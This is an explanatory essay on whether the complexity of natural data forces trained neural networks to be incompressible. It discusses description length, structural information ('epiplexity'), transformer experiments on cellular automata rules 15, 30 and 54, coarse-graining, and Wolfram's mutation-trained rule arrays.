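# Whether the complexity of natural data forces trained models to be incompressible

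## The argument that a messy world makes messy models

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The code for the procedure fits on a few pages, but the result is a file of millions or billions of numbers. A person who reads the file learns almost nothing about how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog or chooses the next word of a sentence.

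Engineers would like a shorter description of such a file because it would take less storage and computation to use. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, would like one because they hope to follow and check the computation. A common argument holds that no short description exists for networks trained on natural data, such as photographs or written text, because the data are complicated and anything that predicts them well must be complicated too. The opposing view is that natural data have structure, that networks learn this structure, and that a short description can capture it. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use "incompressible" in at least three senses, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

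### Where the argument comes from

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, argues that a messy and complex world will make the networks that learn from it messy and complex. Elton worked on medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health and was asking how doctors could trust a network's diagnosis. Elton bases part of the case on "double descent", a pattern in which a network's error on new examples first falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again once the network is large enough to fit every training example exactly. Elton takes this as a sign that large networks pass smoothly between neighbouring training examples and extract no high-level rules. An example from Elton's own work concerns the L1 vertebra, which a radiologist finds by scanning down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and taking the next one. Elton's networks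 for the same task were brittle, which suggested that they used a cruder cue, perhaps a bright object just above the kidneys.

Elton grants that a few readable rules can often approximate a network's outputs, but objects that such rules misdescribe the mechanism. Elton suggests instead a "meta-level explanation" in terms of the network's data, architecture, learning rule and objective, much as a biologist explains an animal's behaviour by its evolution.

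Elton relies on Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) for evidence that compression fails. They contrast the hundred or so lines of code that define an image-recognition network with the millions of weights that training produces, and use games to explain what they mean by compressible. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a compact way to judge a position in Go. Knowledge of Go also has a heavy tail, so a player who has learned any small set of rules still lacks much of the information that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to resemble Go, and systems with a broad range of human abilities to be even harder to compress. They report that researchers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below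 about 100,000 parameters, and that even the shrunken networks made no sense to a human reader.

Lillicrap and Kording expect this because much of the world consists of peculiarities. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and nobody is born knowing them. A person recognises about 30,000 categories of object and has a similar stock of facts about each. They conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, and that only the training recipe is compact.

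Lillicrap and Kording also reject a hopeful analogy with physics. A gas contains too many atoms for anyone to list, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict how it behaves. Replacing a detailed description with a few large-scale quantities is called coarse-graining. It works for a gas because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting how they behave. Each cell in a brain may be unique and still affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. Still, Lillicrap and Kording are more cautious than a reader of Elton might expect. They allow that an intermediate language may one day describe trained networks compactly, and they suggest that people who doubt this should look for a proof.

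Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and large artificial networks both learn by "direct fit": with enough parameters and a dense enough sample of the world, a network can handle a new case by interpolating between similar cases, without having to find the rule behind them. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. Its predictions lay on the true curve for new inputs within that range but failed for inputs beyond it, out to −15 and 15, although a formula with one free parameter would have got the whole wave right. They then trained the same network on 30,000 points from a wider stretch of data in which the sine wave gave way to a random walk, a curve with no formula behind it. The network also fitted the random walk, for which the sine formula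 would have been useless.

The sine-wave experiment gives the messy-world argument less support than it seems to. The data came from one formula plus noise and did not require the 180,600 weights that Hasson and colleagues chose to give the network. The trained weights also have a short description, since anyone can rebuild them from the formula, the training code and the seeds of the random-number generator. Hasson and colleagues also deny that the world is arbitrary. They call it "hardly random" and list a structured world first among the conditions under which direct fit works. As evidence they cite an experiment in which a network memorised images with shuffled labels but then could not label new images, whereas the same network trained on the correct labels could.

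The 2023 forum essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* attributes the complexity of trained models to their subject matter rather than to the training method. It argues that any other kind of machine-learning model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4, then a leading language model, would obviously be no simpler, because its internal representations would have to cover everything people write about.

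Put together, these writers' reasoning comes to three premises:

1. Natural data are complex.
2. A model that predicts the data well must contain that complexity.
3. What the model contains cannot be shortened.

### The opposite expectation

In *Book Review*, the forum writer johnswentworth describes giving up the same expectation. Nobody designed organisms or deep networks for human understanding, so johnswentworth saw no reason why they should have a structure that humans could follow, until reading Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. One of the systems Alon examines is the network of proteins that switch genes on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*. His map of it has 424 nodes and 519 connections. Forty nodes regulate themselves, compared with about one if the wiring were random. The network also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which one node acts on another both directly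 and through a third, compared with about two under random wiring. Although evolution works by random tinkering, it has settled on a small set of parts, and Alon can explain what many of them are for. A feed-forward loop, for instance, can act as a filter or generate a pulse.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues similarly claim in *Zoom In* that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in an artificial network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons.

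It is doubtful how far the biology carries over. A textbook covers the mechanisms that biologists have worked out, so it is little guide to how common the others are. Bacteria may also be an easy case. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that for decades most of what biologists knew about gene regulation came from simple organisms whose principles are generally straightforward, and that regulation in organisms like humans has turned out to be far more complicated, with overlapping systems of control. Motif counts prove that the wiring is not random, so its description can be shortened by some amount, but they don't show how long the rest of the description would be.

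### Measuring complexity in bits

Both sides so far rely on words like "messy" and "simple". Information theory instead uses description length, the number of bits in a code that someone can use to rebuild a model or dataset.

Prediction is linked to code length through the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a model that assigns probabilities, the loss on an outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that outcome. An outcome given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Standard coding methods can turn any such model into a compressor whose output is almost exactly as long as the model's total loss in bits, so predicting better is equivalent to compressing better. Entropy is the lowest average loss that any model could reach, and a model reaches it only by giving every outcome its true probability.

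Unlike entropy, which describes a source of data, Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, with no limit on running time. A million binary digits of π look patternless but have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program computes them. Most strings have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even 10 bits.

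A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits this kind of claim, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It implies that any formal system has a threshold, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. So although almost all long strings are incompressible, nobody can prove that a given one is. A trained network runs to millions of bits or more, so the proof that Lillicrap and Kording would like to see is impossible for any individual network if "no compact description" means no short program of any kind. The remaining evidence consists of failed attempts to find a compact description and arguments about how the data arose.

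Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity separates a model from the data it describes. A two-part code does. It gives the bits for a model first, and then the bits for the data given that model:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log 1/P(x | H) ]

Here x is the data, H is a candidate model, L(H) is the number of bits that specify the model, and P(x | H) is the probability the model assigns to the data. A more elaborate model is worth its extra length only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than that length.

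A million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time fill a million bits when written out plainly. The entropy of one flip is 0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/0.1), or about 0.469 bits, so even the best code for the whole sequence needs about 469,000 bits. But the model is only the number 0.9. Ten bits specify a probability to within about one part in two thousand, and the rounding error adds at most about two bits over the million flips. So although the data are complex by any ordinary standard, the best model of them is about 10 bits long, plus a small decoding program whose length is the same for any coin.

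If a table gives each of 1,000 names an unrelated 20-bit number, the numbers fill 20,000 bits, and no code for them will be noticeably shorter. If a dataset lists every entry once, it makes no difference whether those bits are in the model or in the data. But if the dataset is a million lookups, each a name followed by its number, a model without the table needs 20 bits for each number, or 20 million in all. A model with the table needs 20,000 bits for the table and none for the numbers in the lookups. The shortest two-part code then has the whole table in the model, and a predictor that leaves out part of the table will keep making mistakes on the missing entries.

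Lillicrap and Kording's balloons are like the table. People repeatedly mention the facts about balloons, so a model gains by storing them. Storing a stranger's telephone number that occurs once in the training text saves nothing, because the number is more like a run of coin flips.

### Structural and random information

The two-part code still allows a model unlimited time to run, which no real network has. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. Let X be the data, regarded as a random draw from some source, and let T be the amount of computation allowed. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets, and draw samples, within time T, and they pick the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

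P* = argmin over programs P within time T of { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over draws of the data. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the structural information in the data, for which Finzi and colleagues coined the word "epiplexity". The second term, E[log 1/P*(X)], is the random information, or time-bounded entropy, the part that an observer with that much computation cannot predict. The coin flips hold about 10 bits of structural information and 469,000 of random information. The million lookups hold about 20,000 bits of structural information, and their random information is the roughly 10 bits per lookup that it takes to say which name comes next.

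Limiting an observer's computing time can make data look far more complex without making the best model longer. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could describe the string by the seed and the program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with only polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length), nearly every bit of the string counts as random information, while the structural information stays close to a small constant. But a time limit can also make the best model longer. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find their outcome faster than by running every step. An observer without time to do that may do best with a long list of partial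 regularities instead of a short exact law.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers estimate structural information with neural networks. Simply counting the bits in the stored weights can give far too high a figure, especially for a large network that has seen little data. Finzi and colleagues encode the training process instead. A sender and a receiver begin with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the first piece of data in a code based on that network's predictions, both sides train their copies on it, and they carry on in this way to the end of the data. The receiver now holds the data and the trained network, at a cost equal to the sum of all the losses along the way. Subtracting the cost of the same data under the finished network leaves an estimate of the bits in the network itself:

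|P| ≈ sum over steps i of [ log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) ]

Z_i is the piece of data at step i, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of loss against the amount of data, this is the area between the curve and its final value.

Suppose a language model's loss starts at 10 bits per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), falls in a straight line to 4 bits over the first million tokens, and then stays level. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, a triangle of ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. If the model has 10 million parameters at 16 bits each, the stored file is 160 million bits, more than fifty times the estimate. The estimate works out to 0.3 bits per parameter. For the biased coin, the same method gives about 10 bits, which agrees with the earlier count. That is the total extra loss of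 a learner that predicts from the share of heads so far, compared with one that knew the bias from the start.

The area under the curve is a rough estimate because it is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not itself be an upper bound. It also relies on an identity that holds only for programs with unlimited running time. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a second method, in which a student network learns from synthetic data sampled from a teacher network and the code conveys only the differences between the two networks' predictions. This method gives an explicit code with a known running time, but it takes two to ten times as long to compute. The area under the curve is usually several times larger than the second estimate, though both methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

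### The premises in these terms

The first premise is that natural data are complex. Coin flips are complex too, but their best model is only 10 bits long, so the argument works only if natural data are rich in structural information. Finzi and colleagues report that a typical dataset contains orders of magnitude less structural information than random information. For a model with limited computation, most of the information in natural data is noise that a good predictor leaves out. But a small fraction of an enormous quantity can still be large, and the balloon example is a fair reason to think that the structural part of human knowledge is large.

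The second premise is true in that a predictor close to the best achievable loss must contain the structure that the loss depends on, as the lookup table shows. The converse, that everything in a trained network came from the data, is doubtful. Elton describes a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Networks of equal accuracy gave different pictures of what they had used, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. Elton also warns that such pictures are unreliable, so the finding is suggestive at best. But if two networks predict equally well by different means, the data cannot have required whatever is unique to either.

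The third premise is trivially true of the shortest program P*, because by definition no shorter program makes the same predictions within the time limit. This holds for the 10-bit model of a coin as much as for a model of all human text, so it is not evidence of messiness. The premise is usually false of the weights as stored. Lillicrap and Kording themselves cite work on a network called SqueezeNet, which matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, with 50 times fewer parameters and a file of half a megabyte.

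### Three senses of "incompressible"

An engineer who calls a network incompressible usually means that no code for it is shorter than the stored weights. A network stored at 16 bits per weight would then have to hold 16 bits of information in each weight. SqueezeNet is evidence against this for image networks like AlexNet, since most of AlexNet's parameters turned out to be unnecessary for its accuracy.

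Lillicrap and Kording's own claim is mostly about absolute size. A network with 100,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes up 3.2 million bits, or 400 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of a 70,000-word book. That is much smaller than the networks researchers started from, but still far larger than three rules for tic-tac-toe. Researchers reached this size with the methods of 2019, so the shortest adequate network is at most this large, but how much smaller it could be is unknown.

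Elton is mainly worried about the lack of a readable explanation, an account of how the model computes its outputs that a person can follow and check. Readability is separate from length. A well-compressed file looks like random bits, because any pattern a reader could spot could be used to shorten it further, so the shortest code for a network is likely to be among the hardest to read. By contrast, anyone can read the table of 1,000 numbers, even though no one can shorten it.

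Lillicrap and Kording write that understanding a system has, so far at least, required a compact description of it. The table of 1,000 entries is an exception because a reader can check each entry independently. A table of a million entries would take longer to read but would be no harder to understand. A network of 100,000 weights can't be read one part at a time if most of the weights contribute to most of the outputs. Whether its parts can be read separately depends on how information is arranged in the network, which can't be determined from its description length.

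## Predicting cellular automata

Nobody can write down the full process that produces photographs or text, so it is hard to tell how much of a trained network's length is needed to model them. Cellular automata are simple programs that produce rows of 0s and 1s, some of which look random. Because the whole program is known, researchers can compare its length with that of a network trained to predict its output.

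An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes a new value that depends on three old ones: its own and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed these automata in the 1980s, numbered the rules by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

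| Old left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Put another way, each cell copies its left neighbour, but flips the copy if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

```
step 0   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
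step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

For example, the middle cell at step 2 is 0 because the three cells above it at step 1 are 111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and no one has found a pattern in it.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behavior. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call this classification somewhat subjective because there is no agreed procedure for it.

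| Class | Long-run behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles into a steady state from any starting row | Rule 128 |
| 2 | Repeating or nested patterns | Rule 15 |
| 3 | Looks random | Rules 30 and 146 |
| 4 | A mixture of random-looking and regular structures | Rules 54 and 110 |

The regular structures in class 4 include gliders, which are small patterns that keep their form as they move along the row.

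### How much of irreducibility is proved

Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the millionth row faster than by running a million steps. Rule 15, by contrast, can be predicted with one line of arithmetic. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After a million steps, it holds the value that started a million places to its left, because an even number of flips cancels out.

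Irreducibility is hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that if a predictor must go through exactly the same steps as the automaton, a program with slightly different steps counts as a shortcut even when it saves no time. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) offers a definition that allows such variations. It proves that if a process meets this definition, no computation of the nth state can be faster than the simulation itself, but which rules meet it still has to be shown.

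The best evidence concerns rule 110, which Cook proved universal in 2004, meaning it can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes the right program. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) explains that the proof uses cyclic tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, add a fixed block to the end. But universality alone does not make a rule hard to predict. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can embed any computation but cannot do so efficiently if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

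Neary and Woods proved a stronger result, cited in *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. If anyone found a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem, every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time would have one too. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* is therefore right to call such problems the most likely to be inherently sequential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and describes rule 110 as allowing no shortcuts at all, but P-completeness does not exclude modest shortcuts, and it concerns the hardest starting rows rather than typical ones.

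The evidence that the other complex rules are universal is much weaker. Finzi and colleagues state in an appendix that rule 54 is proven universal, but they give no reference, and the specialist literature does not support them. *Computation and Universality* (2013) reports that nobody had offered a proof. According to *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54* (2014), researchers had built basic logic functions from colliding gliders, but not a Turing machine.

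Rule 30 is no better understood. Wolfram has offered prizes for answering three questions about its middle column: whether it ever starts to repeat, how often each value occurs, and how much work it takes to compute a given cell. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column settles permanently on 0 or on 1 if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. A column could still end up alternating between 0 and 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small versions of one kind of shortcut, a machine that reads the binary digits of the step number, lowest digit first, and then outputs the middle cell. Such a machine would be very fast, since it would read only 20 digits to compute the cell at step one million. Using the first 131,072 cells of the column, the paper shows that any such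 machine needs at least 8,191 internal states.

*Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* (2014) proves that many rules are simple to predict. It leaves the question open for 33 others, including rules 30, 54, 110 and 146.

### Three rules and three models

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict rules 15, 30 and 54 and measured how much structural information each rule left in the network. Each example paired a row of 64 cells with the row that the rule produced from it 48 steps later. They made the starting rows by running the rule on random rows for 1,000 steps, so that the examples would show its settled behaviour. The networks were transformers, the design behind current language models, with a stack of one to nine processing blocks. The later rows came to 100 million tokens, or about 1.6 million rows at one token per cell.

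| Rule | What each cell does | Loss during training | Random information | Structural information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Falls quickly to its final level | Low | Low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps its value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

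If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps of rule 15 just move the pattern 48 places to the right, so a network only has to learn to copy each cell from a fixed distance. Under rule 30, the trained networks did no better than guessing and had learned almost nothing. Each cell therefore took about one bit to encode, which puts the random information in the dataset at close to 100 million bits. Under rule 54, the networks kept improving as they received more computation, and the code needed to describe them grew long.

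Elton argues that messy data lead to a messy model. Rule 30 produces the messiest rows of the three rules by ordinary standards, yet it left almost no structure in the network. Rule 54, which looks less random, left the most. The length of the generating program does not predict the length of the model either, since the three programs differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule. Researchers therefore have to measure how much structure a dataset will put into a network, because they cannot reliably infer it from the look of the data or the simplicity of their source.

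A defender of the messy-world argument could fairly reply that it concerns networks that predict their data well, and that the rule 30 networks were short because they failed to. Rule 54 is closer to the case Elton has in mind, and the networks trained on it did grow. This supports a narrower claim, that a network of this kind may need a long description to make progress in predicting complicated data. But the world that produced the rule 54 data was simple, so a messy world can't explain why those networks were long.

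A particular kind of limit on computation made some of these networks long and left others unable to predict the cells. Computing the last row from the first takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries. By a rough count, even the smallest of the transformers performs hundreds of thousands of arithmetic operations per row, so direct simulation takes less computation. The formal definition of structural information covers every program that runs within the time limit. Taken literally, it would give all three datasets a tiny amount of both kinds of information, because a few lines of code predict every cell exactly. The measured values instead describe what transformers learn from examples. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture and one training method among the sources of error, and in most cases they expect it to have little effect on how datasets compare.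 For these three datasets, however, it accounts for the measured differences.

The network probably had too few consecutive steps, rather than too little total computation. A transformer does many computations in parallel, but for each output it has only one round of processing per block. To cover 48 steps in nine blocks, it has to advance more than five steps per block. A cell's value five steps ahead depends on 11 cells, which can form 2,048 patterns, and the network would have to learn the right answer for all of them without ever seeing an intermediate row in training. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict only 8 steps of rule 30, and it reached the lowest possible loss. It always fell short of that loss when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

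### More computation and a shorter model

If limited computation made the rule 54 networks long, a network that had enough computation to run the rule should be shorter. Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of rule 54. One group of networks predicted the final row directly. Another group, the "looped" networks, predicted intermediate rows first, each from the ones before. With 16 loops, a network moves ahead four steps at a time.

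To keep the comparison fair, they charged the looped networks for the intermediate rows, both in running time and in code length. The cost of the final row then obeys

log 1/P(final row) ≤ sum over k from 1 to 16 of log 1/P(row at step 4k | earlier rows)

because there may be several paths to the correct final row, and the probability of the true path can't exceed the total for all of them.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part code. As the compute budget grew, they predicted better and their own descriptions grew longer. Past a certain budget, the looped networks gave the shorter code, and both the total code length and the structural information dropped sharply, probably because the looped networks had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

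Splitting the task into 2, 4 or 8 loops brought no advantage. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the prediction within each loop was still too hard for writing out the intermediate rows to be worthwhile. This is consistent with how quickly the number of possible patterns grows. A cell four steps ahead depends on 9 cells, which can form 512 patterns, whereas a cell eight steps ahead depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072.

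Finzi and colleagues believe that the direct networks learned to recognise gliders and predict the results of collisions, rather than learning the rule. An observer who can't run every step can still predict roughly where a glider will be, but each further kind of glider or collision makes the description longer. *Computation and Universality* lists four basic gliders for rule 54 and twelve for rule 110. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on losses and code lengths, and the experiment did not include a search for gliders inside the networks.

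Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence. They call a process emergent if two observers, one with much more computation than the other, need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the weaker observer needs a longer model to predict many steps. The difference in length must also grow without limit as the system gets larger. Their main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with many patterns that move and collide. They have not proved that it meets the definition, and an experiment on rows of one size can't establish what happens as rows grow without limit.

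The looped networks were also trained on the correct intermediate rows, which natural data rarely include. For example, nobody has the intermediate states of the process that leads from the laws of physics to a newspaper article. Finzi and colleagues also think the brute-force solution is rarely feasible. In principle, a simulation of basic physics might be a short model of natural data, but they think it would probably take more computation than any physical observer could have. With natural data and realistic compute budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, as it did at first for the direct networks.

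### Hidden inputs

A model can also become more complex than the process that generated its data when it has to infer something that process started with. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. The author may choose the murderer first and write the story around that choice, while a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the evidence.

A small version of the experiment used rule 30. A program drew a random row of 32 cells and ran the rule for 4 steps. The network had to predict the result from the starting row with its first h cells removed, where h was between 0 and 5. The program that generates this data barely changes with h, because deleting cells takes little code.

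The program only runs the rule forwards, but the predictor must also reason backwards from the output to the input. Suppose a hidden cell x has a 0 and then a 1 to its right. Under rule 30, the 0 becomes the opposite of x. Before seeing that new value, the predictor can only guess it, with an expected loss of 1 bit. After seeing it, the predictor can recover x and use it to predict the remaining cells correctly.

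With h hidden cells, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the lowest possible loss is h bits for the whole result. The networks reached this loss for every h, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of running all 2^h candidates forward and discarding those inconsistent with the visible output. The structural information in the networks also grew with h.

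Brute force becomes impractical as h increases, so Finzi and colleagues also tried a problem with an efficient solution. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had 8 symbols and its own table of probabilities. The network received the table with the entries for h of the symbols missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols to predict. It can look up every probability if it has the full table, or estimate them all by counting which symbols have followed which if it has none. When only part of the table is missing, it needs both methods, and the final loss matched what the two can achieve together. The networks held more structural information when h was between 1 and 7 than when it was 0 or 8.

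This result is more informative than the one for rule 30. Hiding the whole table makes the sequence harder to predict than hiding half of it, but the trained network stores less. The model's length increased with the number of methods it needed, not with the amount of information hidden from it. The program that generated the data contained no counting method.

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much larger the best model can be than the program that generated its data, even when the model has more running time than the program. They have not proved this, but they do prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the structural information for an observer with polynomial time can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they describe as a very modest amount. This growth disappears for an observer with unlimited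 time, because a short program can try every hidden input in turn.

### Asking for less detail

So far the networks had to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a complex rule becomes predictable for someone who wants only the large-scale picture. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a second automaton that gives the right symbols without reference to the original cells. The condition is

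C(f_A^(T·t) a(0)) = f_B^t C(a(0))

Here a(0) is the starting row, f_A is the detailed rule, f_B is the coarse rule, C is the map from blocks to symbols, and T is the number of detailed steps in one coarse step. For every starting row, running the detailed rule for T·t steps and then applying C must give the same row as applying C first and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

Their best example is rule 146, a class 3 rule that outputs 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001. They took blocks of three cells and wrote 1 for a block of 111 and 0 for any other block. The coarse rule turns out to be rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. On a ring of 15 cells it works as follows:

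| Step of rule 146 | Cells in blocks of three | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 010 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 001 | |
| 2 | 110 001 111 101 010 | |
| 3 | 001 010 111 000 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

One step of rule 128 also takes 0 1 1 1 0 to 0 0 1 0 0. This match holds for every row because rule 146 produces three consecutive 1s only from five consecutive 1s. A block of 111 after three steps must therefore come from nine 1s, which fill the block and both of its neighbours.

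Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that coarse-graining can discard. Some differences between blocks never affect what happens later, and dropping them leaves a rule just as complex as the original. Other differences do affect later cells but never show up in the coarse symbols. Coarse-graining can turn a class 3 rule into a class 1 rule, as it did with rule 146, only by dropping details of this second kind. The resulting coarse rule can't account for everything the original can do.

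They searched for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary rules and found at least one for 240 of them, including members of every class. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under reflection or exchange of 0 and 1. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse-graining or whether a search with more computing power would have found one.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because the search counted any coarse-graining that met the condition, however little it predicts. Rule 110, for example, reduces to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if a block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the first coarse step on. This prediction about a universal automaton is correct but gives almost no information. Rule 54, which filled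 the networks with structure, also reduces to rule 0. The other coarse-grainings of rule 110 that Israeli and Goldenfeld report keep most of the detail. With blocks of 11 cells, they could drop only 463 of the 2,048 possible symbols.

They also give a less trivial, artificial case. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, so anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits with a simple rule. An irreducible system can therefore have a predictable part that is worth knowing about, although here they built that part in themselves.

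Even for rule 146, the coarse rule captures little of the detail. From a random starting row, only one block in 512 is 111 after one coarse step, and one in 32,768 after two. After 16 coarse steps (the 48 steps of the transformer experiment), a block can be 111 only if 99 neighbouring cells all started as 1s. The coarse rule correctly predicts that long runs of 1s shrink from both ends, but it would hardly help a network that has to predict every cell.

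Its failure on rule 30 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. An exact coarse-graining has to hold for every starting row, while a network can lower its loss using any regularity that holds more often than not, so a rule with no exact coarse-graining could still contain plenty for a network to learn. The transformers learned no such regularity for rule 30 at 48 steps, but this too is a record of failed attempts, which doesn't prove that none exists.

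## Small systems trained by random mutation

The networks trained on rule 54 probably grew long because they had too few consecutive steps to run a short rule. Training could also make a model messy by finding a complicated solution to a task that has a simple one. Wolfram argues this in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, an essay from August 2024 that he republished as a book in October 2025. He attributes the mess almost entirely to the search rather than to the complexity of the data.

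### Rule arrays

A rule array is a cellular automaton in which each cell at each step has its own rule, chosen from a short list. An array of 100 cells and 60 steps therefore contains 6,000 choices, which Wolfram treats as a crude version of a neural network's weights. Each training step changes the rule at one random place, runs the array, and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

In one task, the array starts from a row with a single 1, and the pattern has to survive for exactly 50 steps before every cell becomes 0. The two available rules are 4 and 146:

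| Old left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This task has an easy solution. Rule 4 keeps a lone 1 in place forever because it turns 010 into 1, while rule 146 turns 010 into 0. An engineer can therefore use rule 146 directly below the 1 at the step when the pattern should end, and rule 4 everywhere else. The 1 then disappears, and nothing grows back because both rules turn 000 into 0. In an array with 6,000 places, specifying the one that uses rule 146 takes about 13 bits.

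Random mutation also reached a lifetime of exactly 50. A few runs ended in simple arrays after a handful of changes, but most ended in irregular patterns that happened to die out at the right step, and these patterns differed from run to run. The search scores only the lifetime, so it doesn't favour simple arrays.

Wolfram also trained arrays to compute a step-shaped function of one number. The position of a single 1 in the first row stands for x, and the position of the 1 in the last row should stand for f(x). After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to the right answers. Other runs nearly always succeeded too, each with a different array, and Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in any of them.

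### No general explanation

Simple programs produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, and Wolfram concludes that training picks out some that happens to fit the goal rather than building a mechanism. It is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were available. A person can trace every step of a trained system but should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of how it works. Wolfram expects the computations that training finds to be generally irreducible, and thinks that machine learning would probably lose its successes if people insisted on solutions they could understand.

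According to Wolfram, every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, which follow simple laws even though the whole system does not. The large-scale behaviour of a gas is an example. Large trained systems have such regularities too, including their smooth loss curves during training. But Wolfram isn't sure that any of these regularities will reveal how a system processes information.

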